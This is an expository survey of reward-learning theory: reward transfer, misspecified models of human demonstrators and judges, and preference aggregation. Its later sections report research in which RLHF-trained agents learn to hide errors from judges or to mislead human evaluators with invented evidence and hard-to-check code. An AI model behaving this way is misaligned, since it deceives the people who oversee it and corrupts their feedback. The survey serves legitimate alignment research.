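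A learned reward can transfer to a new environment without being fully identified, because the learner only needs to resolve the differences that matter there. The same paper gives conditions for this. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that environments with linearly independent transition matrices guarantee transfer even when the reward is not fully identified.

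Meeting such a condition in theory may still not help much with real data. Suppose an operation cures 50 percent of patients at one hospital and 51 percent at another, and the rest die. The difference in reward between cure and death is then 100 times the difference between the operation's average values at the two hospitals. If the learner's estimate of one average is wrong by 0.1, its estimate of the difference in reward is wrong by 10, and it misjudges the value of a guaranteed cure by about 5. A test therefore has to check that two environments differ enough for the amount of data available, not only that they differ. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies how well rewards learned under an entropy bonus or similar model carry over to new environments.

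The assumption of a shared reward is harder to justify. Two patients who choose differently may face different odds, or one may mind dying less. Following one patient over many years avoids that problem but assumes their values do not change. The observer must also know each patient's discount factor, which is hard to infer from behaviour.

It may be simpler to ask the patient to compare a cure with death, which would show that the two are not worth the same. In the theory, this works because comparisons of separate outcomes can detect successor redistribution, while choices about the operation cannot. If the comparisons include short clips and the noise has the assumed form, they also determine the reward for each possible step, so Theorems 52 to 55 do not apply to them. The learned reward can then remain correct under new transition probabilities and a new discount factor. It can still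 fail if the new environment allows steps that were impossible in the old one. Skalse and colleagues note that if the reachable states are very different, the learned reward there will depend mostly on the algorithm's inductive biases.

They also prove that combining two data sources leaves less ambiguity than either alone, unless one already settles everything the other does. Their examples suggest that most sources are ambiguous in similar ways within a single environment, so combining sources may help less than combining data from different environments.

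A version of the same problem arises with language models. *Learning from Failures* (2025) models the reward for an answer as a weighted sum of features taken from a trained network, and notes that many sets of weights can explain the same preferences. Suppose the preferred answer in every pair is more accurate and longer, by equal amounts. Any weights with a positive sum then explain the choices, including −1 for accuracy and 2 for length. A model trained with those weights would learn to write long, inaccurate answers. Even exact preference frequencies would reveal only the sum of the weights.

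The remedy again is data in which the two features vary separately. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) proves that a learner can separate the relevant features from the spurious ones by using several environments. The theorem assumes, among other things, that only the spurious features change between environments, and that the reward depends on the relevant features in the same way in all of them. If people in one environment actually want longer answers, length is not spurious there and the assumption fails. The theorem also identifies the relevant features only up to an invertible transformation, so it does not determine how much each one contributes to the reward.

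### How much a preference for simple rewards helps

The most natural objection to the transfer theorems is that real learning algorithms tend to favor some of the reward functions that fit the data over others. Someone might reasonably doubt that any algorithm would learn a reward of 180 for visiting a shop and −200 for leaving it.

Skalse and Abate's Theorem 77 partly answers whether extra assumptions can make up for ambiguous data. If two reward functions produce the same data, a learner with a fixed preference picks the same function in both cases. When the two require different results, that choice must be wrong for at least one of them. So a preference for simple rewards cannot give a guarantee that covers every possible true reward. Assumptions about the true reward alone aren't enough either, because each possible true reward produces the same data as some functions that transfer badly.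 A guarantee needs assumptions about both the learner's preference and the true reward, as in Skalse's scheme with a set of likely reward functions.

Much then depends on what counts as simple. Skalse and Abate consider requiring the reward to depend only on the state and action, and not on what happens next. No two such functions differ by redistribution alone, so Theorems 52 and 53 no longer apply directly. But redistribution combined with potential shaping can still lead to wrong advice, because it can move the hidden stakes one step later. Suppose the operation itself is worth 1, and the patient then receives 100 in the state that follows a cure and −100 in the state that follows death. These later rewards cancel at even odds. At the hospital with a cure rate of 0.49 and a discount factor of 0.9, they add 0.9 × (49 − 51) = −1.8, so the operation is worth −0.8 and the advice is still wrong.

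A stricter rule allows reward for only one kind of step. No two functions that satisfy it differ by potential shaping, which removes the basis of Theorems 54 and 55. However, few human goals are so narrow. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies the milder assumptions that the reward is sparse or has low rank.

A limit on the size of rewards is easier to defend, and it can limit the damage from a small enough change in the environment. Suppose a cure is worth 1 + k and death 1 − k, with k at most 10. At a cure rate of 0.49, the operation is then worth at least 0.8, so accepting it is still right whichever function is true. The theorems hold for arbitrarily small changes because they allow arbitrarily large hidden rewards. Even with the limit, a larger change can do harm in this example, since at a cure rate of 0.4 the operation could be worth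 −1. In the grid example, the robot went the wrong way even though no reward was larger than 2.

The operation also shows why a preference for small or simple rewards can be dangerous. Giving both outcomes the same small reward is, by any ordinary measure, the simpler explanation of the patient's choices, but it absurdly implies that the patient does not care whether they survive. An assistant that preferred this explanation would recommend the operation even if the chance of a cure fell to 1 percent. People find the other explanation obvious because they already know how patients feel about death. A learner would need to get that knowledge from somewhere other than the choices it observed. A language model may have much of it from its training text, but the theorems give no way to tell whether it has enough.

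## Learning from demonstrations when the model of the demonstrator is wrong

The theorems on what demonstrations reveal assume that the learner knows how people turn preferences into behaviour. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) expect every model of this process to contain some errors, except perhaps in narrow domains. People discount the future unevenly, weigh losses more heavily than gains and misjudge the world they act in. Hong and colleagues cite studies in which people underestimated the inertia of a moving object and overestimated their control over chance events. The important question is therefore which errors a learner can make and still end up with a usable reward function.

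### Two definitions of robustness

Let f be the model that the learner assumes and g the way behaviour really arises. Each turns a reward function into a policy. A person whose true reward is $R^\star$ follows the policy $g(R^\star)$, and with unlimited data the learner settles on some reward function $R_H$ that would explain this policy if the model were right:

$$f(R_H) = g(R^\star)$$

Under the stricter definition, f is robust to g if every such $R_H$ is equivalent to $R^\star$, whatever $R^\star$ is. "Equivalent" can mean that the two rewards order policies the same way or, more weakly, that they have the same optimal policies. The other definition requires only that $R_H$ lie within a distance ε of $R^\star$. Skalse and Abate usually use the STARC distance for this.

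Both definitions add two conditions. First, the model must meet the same standard when it is correct, which excludes cases where a flaw in the model and a quirk of the person cancel out. Second, the person must never behave in a way the model rules out, because different algorithms would handle such behavior differently.

### Errors that the standard models tolerate

For the stricter definition, Theorems 56 to 59 in Skalse and Abate give these answers:

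| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the policy order | Errors that preserve the optimal policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | none | none |
| Boltzmann rationality | only a wrong noise parameter β | any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often |
| Maximum causal entropy | only a wrong weight on the entropy bonus | no simple description known |

A wrong β is harmless because it only changes the scale of the inferred rewards. If the kitchen owner's β is really 2 and the learner assumes 1, the learner infers differences in value twice as large as the true ones, but doubling all rewards does not change how policies are ranked. This holds even if β depends on the person's reward function.

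However, β must be the same in every state. If the owner has a β of 1 when the kitchen is dirty but is more careless when it is clean, with a β of 0.5, they scrub a clean kitchen 38 percent of the time instead of 27 percent. A learner that assumes a β of 1 throughout infers a penalty for scrubbing a clean kitchen that is half the true one. It therefore ranks always scrubbing above always resting, although the true reward ranks them the other way round.

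The learner still gets the best policy right in this example, as Theorem 56 implies. The theorem holds even if the demonstrator is very careless, but not if a bias makes a worse action the most common one. If an owner usually puts off the scrubbing, the learner will infer that they prefer a dirty kitchen. Even confusing two of the standard models can cause this kind of error. For example, someone who maximises causal entropy may usually take the direct train because they sometimes miss connections. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality will conclude that the direct train is best even for an agent that never misses a connection.

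The optimality model tolerates no error because the set of best actions in each state contains exactly the information needed to work out the optimal policies. Any change to that set changes which policies are inferred to be optimal. Boltzmann frequencies also reveal the overall scale of the rewards. The policy order doesn't depend on that scale, so an error confined to it does no harm.

The second definition also has an exact answer, at least for Boltzmann rationality and causal entropy and for distances below 0.5. The learner stays within ε of the true reward function exactly when, for every reward function, people who have it behave as the model predicts for some reward function within ε of it. Skalse and Abate admit that their formal version of this condition is opaque, and applying it requires translating a bias into an equivalent change of reward, as with the careless owner and the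 halved penalty. They therefore go on to study particular kinds of error.

### A slightly wrong discount factor or transition function

As the detour to the shop showed, potential shaping that cancels out at one discount factor can leave a gain at another. If one room of a house has a potential of 1,000, shaping at a discount factor of 0.99 adds 990 for entering the room and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it on the next step. At 0.98, each brief visit therefore gains

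$$990 - 0.98 \times 1{,}000 = 10$$

A longer stay gains 10 for every step that ends in the room. With a potential of −1,000, the same visits lose 10.

Suppose two people use a discount factor of 0.99, and their reward functions differ only in that one includes the potential of 1,000 and the other the potential of −1,000. They behave identically, so a learner must infer the same reward function for both. If the learner wrongly assumes a discount factor of 0.98, and a robot then uses the learned function at 0.98, the robot ought to seek out the room for one person and avoid it for the other. With larger potentials, the distance between the two true reward functions, measured at 0.98, grows to almost 1. The learned function must then be about 0.5 or more away from at least one of them.

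Running the robot with a discount factor of 0.99 does not restore the guarantee. A learner that assumes 0.98 cannot detect an extra reward of 980 for entering the room and −1,000 for leaving it, because the two cancel after discounting. It may therefore include them in the learned reward function, where they reduce the value of each visit by 10 when the discount factor is 0.99.

Theorem 74 in Skalse and Abate shows that any error in the discount factor, however small, rules out a guarantee that the learned reward function is at a distance below 0.5 from the true one. This holds for every model that cannot detect potential shaping, including all three standard ones, in any environment where actions affect what happens next. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the canonical reward functions.

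The theorem requires every reward function that fits the data to be acceptable, so choosing carefully among them can sometimes help. In the earlier example, a learner inferred −0.85 for resting in a dirty kitchen and −1 for scrubbing a clean one. That function predicts the same Boltzmann-rational behaviour at every discount factor. A learner that always chose such functions would recover the owner's policy order even if it assumed the wrong discount factor. But the robot would have to use the function at the owner's real discount factor, which the learner has wrong.

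Theorem 73 is the equivalent result for the transition function, and it relies on successor redistribution. Suppose again that the patient values both a cure and death at 1, so the operation is also worth 1. The real cure rate is 50 percent. A learner that believes it is 51 percent can explain the patient's choices with values of 99 for a cure and −101 for death, because 0.51 × 99 − 0.49 × 101 = 1. At the real cure rate, those values make the operation worth −1, so an assistant that used them would advise against an operation the patient wants.

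Models of the demonstrator are probably usually wrong about discounting. The standard models all assume a constant discount factor, but Skalse and Abate cite a large body of behavioural research, going back at least to Richard Thaler's work in 1981, which suggests that people discount *hyperbolically*, steeply at first and then more gently. Suppose a person gives a reward t days away a weight of 1/(1 + 0.2t). They would take £100 today over £110 tomorrow, because the £110 is worth only £91.67 to them now. But they would wait for £110 in 31 days rather than take £100 in 30, because the £110 is now worth £15.28 to them and the £100 only £14.29. The first choice implies a daily discount factor below about 0.91 and the second implies one above it, so no constant factor fits both.

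Theorem 74 compares one constant discount factor with another, so it does not show how large the error would be for a hyperbolic discounter. Skalse and Abate leave that to later work. But hyperbolic discounting changes more than the value of β, so Theorem 57 already rules out a general guarantee that the learned reward will order policies correctly.

The worst cases in these proofs need large rewards that cancel out. A more ordinary mistake does damage more gradually. Suppose the learner already knows that the kitchen owner gets some reward w for making the kitchen clean and pays some cost for each scrub. Their behaviour in the clean kitchen shows that the cost is 1. In the dirty kitchen, their behaviour shows that scrubbing is better than resting by about 0.854, so

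$$\frac{(1-\gamma)(0.8w - 1)}{1 - 0.2\gamma} = 0.854$$

With the correct discount factor of 0.9, the learner infers that w is 10. If it assumes 0.91, it gets just under 11, which is a tolerable error. If it assumes 0.99, it gets about 87. A robot with that reward function would accept a cleaning method as burdensome as 50 scrubs, which the owner would consider absurd.

### Small disturbances in behaviour

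A model might also be slightly wrong, with people's action frequencies always within some small distance δ of its predictions. Estimating the frequencies from limited data causes this kind of error too. Skalse and Abate prove that the learned reward stays within ε of the true reward under all such errors exactly when the model assigns policies more than δ apart to any two reward functions more than ε apart (Theorem 71). Boltzmann rationality and causal entropy are continuous models, and no continuous model satisfies this condition for any ε below 1, however small δ is (Theorem 72).

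For example, one owner could have the kitchen rewards divided by 1,000, and another could have the negatives of those rewards. If both have a β of 1, each has almost no preference, so every action frequency is within 0.03 percentage points of 50 percent. A tiny disturbance can make one owner look like the other, although they want opposite things.

Skalse and Abate point out that their proof only shows a problem for reward functions very close to zero, which people are unlikely to have and algorithms are unlikely to learn. Setting a minimum size for reward functions seems to fix this, but only if the minimum applies to the part that affects behaviour. In the kitchen example, six of the eight dimensions don't affect behaviour, so a function can be large in those six and still almost zero in the two that do.

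Very large rewards cause a milder version of the problem. With one state and three actions, the reward functions (300, 0, 0) and (200, 100, 0) both make a person with a β of 1 take the first action almost every time, yet the distance between them is 0.26. If the part of the reward that matters is neither tiny nor huge compared with the person's noise, the standardised reward is a continuous function of the action frequencies. A small enough disturbance can then cause only a small error in a fixed environment, which makes Theorem 72 less alarming than it first appears.

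### A more favourable analysis

The bound that Hong and colleagues proved on the average error in the reward gives more grounds for optimism. They describe the reward function by a list of parameters θ, such as the value of reaching a goal, and write θ̃ for the learner's estimate. The bound is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^\star\rVert^2\big] \le \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{KL}(\pi^\star \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

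The right side contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the assumed policy π̃ predicts the person's real choices, averaged over the states the person visits. The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a parameter has made an action less likely, raising it further must not make the action more likely again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets even better. The paper includes a simple navigation problem that violates this assumption, even though the assumption sounds natural.

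The bound applies to the squared error, so halving the guaranteed error requires a quarter of the divergence. Hong and colleagues also show that the divergence grows at most in proportion to an error in the discount factor or the transition function. For the discount factor, the limit is

$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^\star)}\;\lvert\tilde\gamma-\gamma^\star\rvert$$

where |A| is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest possible size of a reward. With two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, this comes to 200. For comparison, a model that gave a one-in-a-million chance to something the person always does would have a divergence of about 14. The guarantee is therefore real but nearly empty for patient people, though the actual error may be far below the limit.

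Skalse and Abate raise three objections. The distance between two lists of parameters is a poor measure of how differently the reward functions rank policies. The analysis assumes that a single reward function fits the data best, which is usually false. And nobody has shown that strong log-concavity holds in typical cases. Hong and colleagues acknowledge all three limitations. The first limitation matters less when a parameter has a plain meaning, such as the place where a spacecraft should land.

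The second objection explains how the two analyses can both be right. Theorems 73 and 74 depend on large rewards that cancel out in the data, and the assumption of a unique best fit excludes such rewards. In the kitchen calculation with one unknown w, a small mistake about the discount factor led to a small mistake about the reward, as the favourable analysis predicts. But the mistake stayed small only because the learner already knew what kinds of thing the owner cared about. A designer may know that for a narrow task, but for a system meant to learn what people want in general, finding it out is a large part of the problem.

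### Experiments with simulated and human demonstrators

Hong and colleagues tested their prediction in three small grid worlds where the learner had to infer the value of a goal. Lava could trap the agent, moves went astray 30 percent of the time, and a closer resting place offered a reward of 1. The simulated people either underestimated how often moves went astray or discounted the future too steeply. In both cases, small errors in the learner's model of these people led to small errors in the inferred value. The same was true in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, where the learner had to infer the horizontal position of the landing pad. The simulated pilots misjudged the power of their engines or were still learning to fly.

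The researchers then collected flights from 10 people and trained a policy to imitate them. The human pilots tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a learner that assumed near-optimal flying was wrong about where they were trying to land. As the researchers mixed more of the imitated human policy into the learner's model, the error in the inferred position fell steadily. This is encouraging evidence from real mistakes, but the test was favourable because the learner had to infer only one number and the researchers could move its model straight towards the right answer. A psychologist revising a theory of human behaviour can't do that.

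The simulations in *Human irrationality* cover a wider range of biases, including optimism, loss aversion, hyperbolic discounting and the illusion of control. Chan, Critch and Dragan generated 20 random environments with 10 states and 2 actions each. The learner had to identify the true reward function among 64 candidates from up to 30 observed steps. It computed the exact probability of each candidate, so errors in the computation could not explain a poor result. When the person had a different bias, a learner that assumed Boltzmann rationality could do worse than one that ignored the behaviour and kept its initial beliefs.

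By contrast, when the learner knew the bias, most biases could make behaviour more informative than perfectly rational behaviour. In a simulated driving task with four possible reward functions, a driver who planned three steps ahead revealed half of the information needed to tell the four apart. One who planned seven steps ahead revealed almost none, because they drove much the same way under all four.

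Knowing the type of bias but not its strength was often enough for the learner to do much better than it did by assuming Boltzmann rationality. Even mistaking a short planning horizon for steep discounting, or the reverse, gave better results than that assumption. These results are consistent with Theorem 74 because the 64 candidates differed only in the rewards for leaving three particular states, each with four possible values. Such a short list leaves little room for the large cancelling rewards that the theorem requires.

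Someone still has to supply the type of bias. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from demonstrations on several similar tasks instead of assuming them. According to *Human irrationality*, this worked only slightly better than assuming Boltzmann rationality, and Shah's team attributed the small improvement to their neural network being a more brittle planner than an exact calculation. Hong and colleagues report that Shah's team also found it hard to learn biases without any prior knowledge of them.

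## Learning from human comparisons when the model of the judge is wrong

Comparisons determine a reward function almost completely when the Bradley–Terry formula accurately describes the judge. Skalse notes in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* that the method assumes labels reflect the reward directly, apart from Boltzmann noise. For this to hold, all the judges must share a single reward function, their mistakes must follow the formula, and they must see everything that affects a clip's value. Developers usually pool answers from many hurried people, so none of these conditions is likely to hold exactly.

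### Judges who want different things

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a judge's answer but never reaches the reward model. This includes the judge's identity, the instructions they followed, and any lapse of attention.

Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather read about topics other than Pell Grants, which are American aid for low-income students. Suppose 80 percent of users are well-off. Essay advice is worth 1 to everyone, while information about grants is worth 0 to the well-off and w to the rest. Essay advice then wins 80 percent of the comparisons, and the learned reward puts it ahead by the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.39. The average value of the grant information is 0.2w, which is greater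 than 1 when w exceeds 5. But the comparisons come out the same whether w is 6 or 600, so the learned reward favors essay advice no matter how much the poorer students would gain from the grant information.

When there are more than two answers, the learned reward follows a voting rule known as the *Borda count*. Write p(a, b) for the share of judgements that favour answer a over answer b, and A for the set of answers. The Borda count of a is

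$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b \in A} p(a,b)$$

or how often a wins against the alternatives on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the learned rewards rank the answers in exactly this order.

The rule can overrule a majority as well as a minority. In this example, 60 percent of students most want interview practice and 40 percent most want essay advice:

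| Answer | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Average value | Comparisons won against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview practice | 10 | 0 | 6 | 60% |
| Essay advice | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 70% |
| List of clubs | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 20% |

Interview practice has the highest average value and beats each of the others by 60 to 40, but essay advice gets the highest learned reward because everyone prefers it to the list of clubs. If the developer leaves the list out of the comparisons, interview practice comes first, so including the list changes what the chatbot learns to say even though nobody ranks it first. The rule also gives judges a reason to lie. If the 60 percent who prefer interview practice pretend to prefer the list to essay advice, essay advice drops to 40 percent against the list and interview practice wins.

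A better algorithm cannot recover the average values from such data. Two populations that differ only in w produce identical votes, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank answers by average value from comparisons with hidden context. Hesitation shows how much a single Boltzmann-rational judge cares, but it doesn't solve the problem when the learner doesn't know who gave which answer. If every student in the grant example follows the Bradley–Terry formula, students choose the grant information in about 36 percent of comparisons when w is 2 and never in more than about 42 percent, however large w is. The learner therefore cannot tell a few desperate students from a somewhat larger number of mildly interested ones.

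The average is a debatable standard. It gives great weight to extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous, and it requires a common scale for different people's gains. But when judges disagree, there is no single true reward until someone decides how to combine their interests, so regret and the STARC distance are undefined until then. Standard training defaults to the Borda count, which few developers would have chosen deliberately.

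Their partial remedy, *distributional preference learning*, gives each answer a spread of possible values instead of one number. They tested it on a public dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The reward model's input didn't show which criterion a rater had used. An ordinary reward model trained on this mixture preferred the harmful response on 25 percent of *jailbreak* prompts, designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. A distributional model that scored each response near the bottom of its spread did so on 13 percent. Its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 percent.

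This kind of caution works when the disagreement is about harm. It would not help the students who need grants, because a cautious score still favours essay advice, which is useful to all users, over grant information, which is useless to most of them. The method can show developers that people disagree, but they still have to decide whose interest should prevail.

### Mistakes that do not follow the formula

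Hidden context can also be ordinary error. If the errors are independent and have the same distribution for every answer, the learned rewards usually rank the answers by average value, even when that distribution differs from the one the formula assumes. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this under a mild further condition, which normal and uniform distributions both meet.

Ranking single histories correctly does not guarantee ranking policies correctly, though, because a policy can be a gamble over histories. Suppose a judge compares histories worth 0, 10 and 100 and answers at random 10 percent of the time. The better history then wins about 95 percent of the time in every pair. A learner that fits the plain Bradley–Terry formula ranks the three histories correctly but places 10 halfway between 0 and 100. It therefore prefers a certain 10 to a 40 percent chance of 100, although the gamble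 is worth 40 on average.

Skalse has sketched what the exact answer should be in the simplest case, where the environment is deterministic and the judge compares histories that can really occur. The learned reward should keep the right policy order if the learner has the wrong *temperature*, meaning the overall amount of noise (the inverse of β), but not if it makes any other mistake. The learner infers differences in return from the odds of the judge's choices. The learned reward ranks all gambles correctly only if every inferred difference is the true one multiplied by the same positive number, and a wrong temperature has exactly that effect. Skalse expects the proof to closely follow the one for Boltzmann-rational demonstrations.

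This reasoning applies most clearly to complete histories with the same starting point. With short clips, at least one other mistake is harmless. Suppose the kitchen owner's true reward function gives 10 for making the kitchen clean, but the owner judges clips by giving 1 for each step that ends with it clean. The learner will infer the second reward function. When the discount factor is 0.9, both functions rank the robot's policies in the same order, as explained earlier under potential shaping.

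Skalse says that a more general analysis of how misspecification affects learning from comparisons remains to be done. The sketch only sorts errors into harmless and harmful, and does not bound the regret when the model of the judge's noise is slightly wrong.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

The formula also assumes that the judge knows what they are comparing. A user who rates a chatbot's answer has usually not read the web pages it consulted, and a programmer may see only the log of what a coding agent did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) models a judge who forms a belief about what happened from what they can see, and prefers the behaviour with the higher expected return under that belief. Standard training treats these preferences as judgements of the behaviour itself. If each course of events always produces the same observations, the agent therefore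 learns to maximise how good its behaviour looks to the judge.

In one of their examples, an agent installs graphics drivers, worth 1, and may then try to install a further package. Success is worth 10 more and failure costs 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, in which case a failure costs 6, because the user dislikes having it hidden. If the log doesn't mention the package, the judge cannot tell whether the agent stopped after the drivers or hid a failure. Suppose installation succeeds half the time and the judge considers the two explanations of a silent log equally likely:

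| Policy | True expected return | Expected return as it looks to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Try the package and show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try the package and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Training therefore favours hiding errors, even though the judge already suspects a hidden failure half the time. With these rewards, showing errors would look better to the judge only if they were more than five-sixths sure of a hidden failure.

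A more suspicious judge can cause the opposite problem. Suppose the package installs only 10 percent of the time and the judge is 90 percent sure that a silent log means a hidden failure. The agent should stop after installing the drivers, for a return of 1, but the judge now estimates that return at −4.4. Trying to install the package openly has an expected return of −2.5, which the judge estimates correctly. The agent therefore learns to make an attempt that will probably fail, because stopping looks even worse to the judge.

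Lang and colleagues call the two patterns *deceptive inflation* and *overjustification*. An agent shows deceptive inflation if, on average, it makes the judge overestimate its return more than a truly optimal policy would, and looks better as a result. It shows overjustification if, on average, it makes the judge underestimate its return less than a truly optimal policy would, but lowers its true return in doing so. They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked and leaves no time to plan what comes next. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything. In their main theorem, they prove that if events fully determine observations, a policy that is optimal according to the judge's feedback but not truly optimal must show at least one of these patterns relative to any truly optimal policy that the feedback would not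 select.

A learner that knows what the judge believes can do better. Two return functions then fit the comparisons equally well exactly when their difference, after adding a constant, averages to zero under every belief the judge might form. Some ambiguity remains in the drivers example, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the judge considers the two equally likely, assigning 11 to both fits the comparisons as well as assigning 111 with errors suppressed and −89 without. An agent trained on the second pair would always suppress errors. The ambiguity disappears in a similar example with a different package. A state has the same reward wherever it occurs, so histories with clear logs also determine the value of histories with unclear logs.

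In small simulations, a learner that took the judge's beliefs into account found the best policy in three of four cases, while standard training found it in none. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the comparisons had left the return ambiguous.

They also prove that, if no ambiguity remains, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes an error in the inferred return that is at most proportional to it. This is more encouraging than the results on demonstrations, where any error in the discount factor can invalidate the guarantee. But the constant of proportionality can be very large when the judge's observations barely distinguish two return functions, and they assume the rest of the model of the judge is correct.

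### Modelling what the judge believed

Nobody forms a probability for every possible course of events inside a computer. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume instead that people think in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or contains a security hole. The true return of a history h is a weighted sum of the features it has, while the judge's score for an observation o is the same weighted sum of the features they believe are there:

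$$G(h) = \sum_i \lambda_i(h)\,R_i \qquad\qquad G_{\text{judge}}(o) = \sum_i \varepsilon_i(o)\,R_i$$

Here λ is the real strength of each feature, ε is the strength the judge believes it has, and R is the set of weights to be learned. If λ and ε are known, the learner can search for weights that explain the scores and then apply them to the real feature strengths.

Suppose a judge scores several pieces of code and overlooks a security hole in one of them. If they notice no holes in the others, their scores contain no information about how bad holes are, and a reward function that favors security holes fits the scores perfectly. Suppose the judge then scores another piece of code with the same features and does spot the hole. They give it −15, whereas they gave 5 to the one where they missed the hole. A learner that accounts for the missed hole can infer that a hole is worth −20 and correct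 the first score to −15. A learner that assumes the judge saw everything would average the apparent effects of the two holes, 0 and −20, and infer that a hole is worth only −10.

Lang and Forré prove that the learner can recover the return from the judge's scores whenever the real features of every possible history are a linear combination of feature lists that the judge believed in at some point. The judge may often be wrong, as long as the learner knows in what way. The learner doesn't need the judge's exact list of features. It can use a richer model if that model can express everything the true one can and the judge's scores still uniquely determine the return.

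For such a model, they suggest using the internal representations of a large AI model as the features. A second version of the AI model would stand in for the judge's beliefs. This might be the same model instructed to think like a typical human evaluator, or an earlier, less capable version from its training. The learner would fit weights that predict human scores from the second version's representations, then apply those weights to the first version's representations.

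This requires several strong assumptions. Human concepts must correspond to linear combinations of the model's internal features, for which there is some evidence, and the model must be capable enough to detect things its judges cannot. The stand-in for the judge must also miss what people miss, both in its answers and in its internal representations. Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of the proposal, since a model can represent a statement as false internally while asserting it. Finally, people must notice each kind of flaw at least some of the time. If they always miss a flaw, their scores contain no information about it, and modeling their beliefs more accurately would not provide any.

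### Evidence that training can mislead judges

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training produces such misleading behaviour in practice. They trained small language models (about 7 billion parameters each) on two tasks where the right answer was known. One was to answer a question about a long passage and argue for the answer, and the other was to write a program. They asked people to judge 250 outputs from before training and 250 from after, without saying which were which. For the questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per judgement. For the programs, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. The judges earned more money for correct judgements.

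| Task and source of the training reward | Change in how often people approved the output | Wrong outputs judged correct, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate. On the questions, they learned to invent or select evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. On the programming task, they wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the judges' own tests despite being wrong. The judges spent at least as long on the later programs as on the earlier ones, so they had not become lazier. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often,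 which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem. Lang and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence of a kind of deception they call inflation.

The exact rates come from small models and judges with little time, and the programming reward imitated human testing rather than being learned from human comparisons. Experts without a time limit might have caught more errors. The 2026 rubric experiments described earlier found a related pattern in newer training methods, but they measured disagreement between judges, not how often a person accepts a wrong answer.

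### Whether assistance removes the assumption

An obvious response is to help the judge with an AI system that can criticise an answer, write test cases, break a task into parts or debate another system in front of the judge. Wen and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that researchers had seldom tested such methods on subtle, misleading errors, the kind that matter here.

In theory, assistance can help a lot even if the judge remains unreliable. In the security hole example, one piece of code where the judge noticed the flaw was enough to correct their score for another. A critic could supply such an observation by sometimes getting people to notice a flaw they would otherwise always miss. But the learner would need to know what the judge believed after hearing the critic, including when the critic had convinced them of a flaw that wasn't there.

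Debate therefore replaces the assumption that the judge sees everything important with the assumptions that one of the debaters will point out anything important the judge misses and that the judge can tell which debater is right. Lang and colleagues observe that letting the judge question the agent directly may similarly avoid the need for a model of the human's beliefs, but it requires a way to find out what the AI system believes and translate that into human concepts. The new assumptions may well be easier to satisfy, since checking a specific criticism usually takes less effort than finding the flaw unaided.

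None of these methods deals with judges who want different things. A debate might convince every well-off student that grants matter a great deal to other people, but if they are still asked which answer they would rather read themselves, most will keep choosing essay advice.

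## Inferring a person's values and errors at the same time

If every fixed model of people is partly wrong, one remedy is to learn the model from data along with the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this requires more than observing behaviour. Very different combinations of values and errors can produce exactly the same behaviour, and preferring simple explanations does not identify the right combination. Their result is the strongest candidate explanation for why reward learning cannot work unaided. Skalse lists it in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* among other people's work that contributes to his aims.

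### One habit and four explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by two things: a reward function R, and a *planner* p, their name for a behavioural model. A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with a person's policy π if

$$p(R) = \pi$$

To give the learner every advantage, they assume it already knows the person's whole policy and the environment. It can therefore predict what the person would do in any situation, and it would learn nothing from further observation.

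Suppose someone always drinks coffee in the morning and never in the evening. If going without is worth 0, at least four pairs fit this habit:

| Planner | Reward for morning coffee | Reward for evening coffee | When an assistant that maximised this reward would serve coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the better option | 1 | −1 | mornings only |
| Always picks the worse option | −1 | 1 | evenings only |
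| Follows the habit whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | makes no difference |
| Gives in to a craving in the morning, picks the better option in the evening | −1 | −1 | never |

The first three rows are versions of what Armstrong and Mindermann call *degenerate* pairs: a fully rational person, a perfectly anti-rational person with the opposite reward function, and a person whose behaviour is unrelated to their reward function. Friends who have heard the coffee drinker talk about quitting would probably choose the fourth row.

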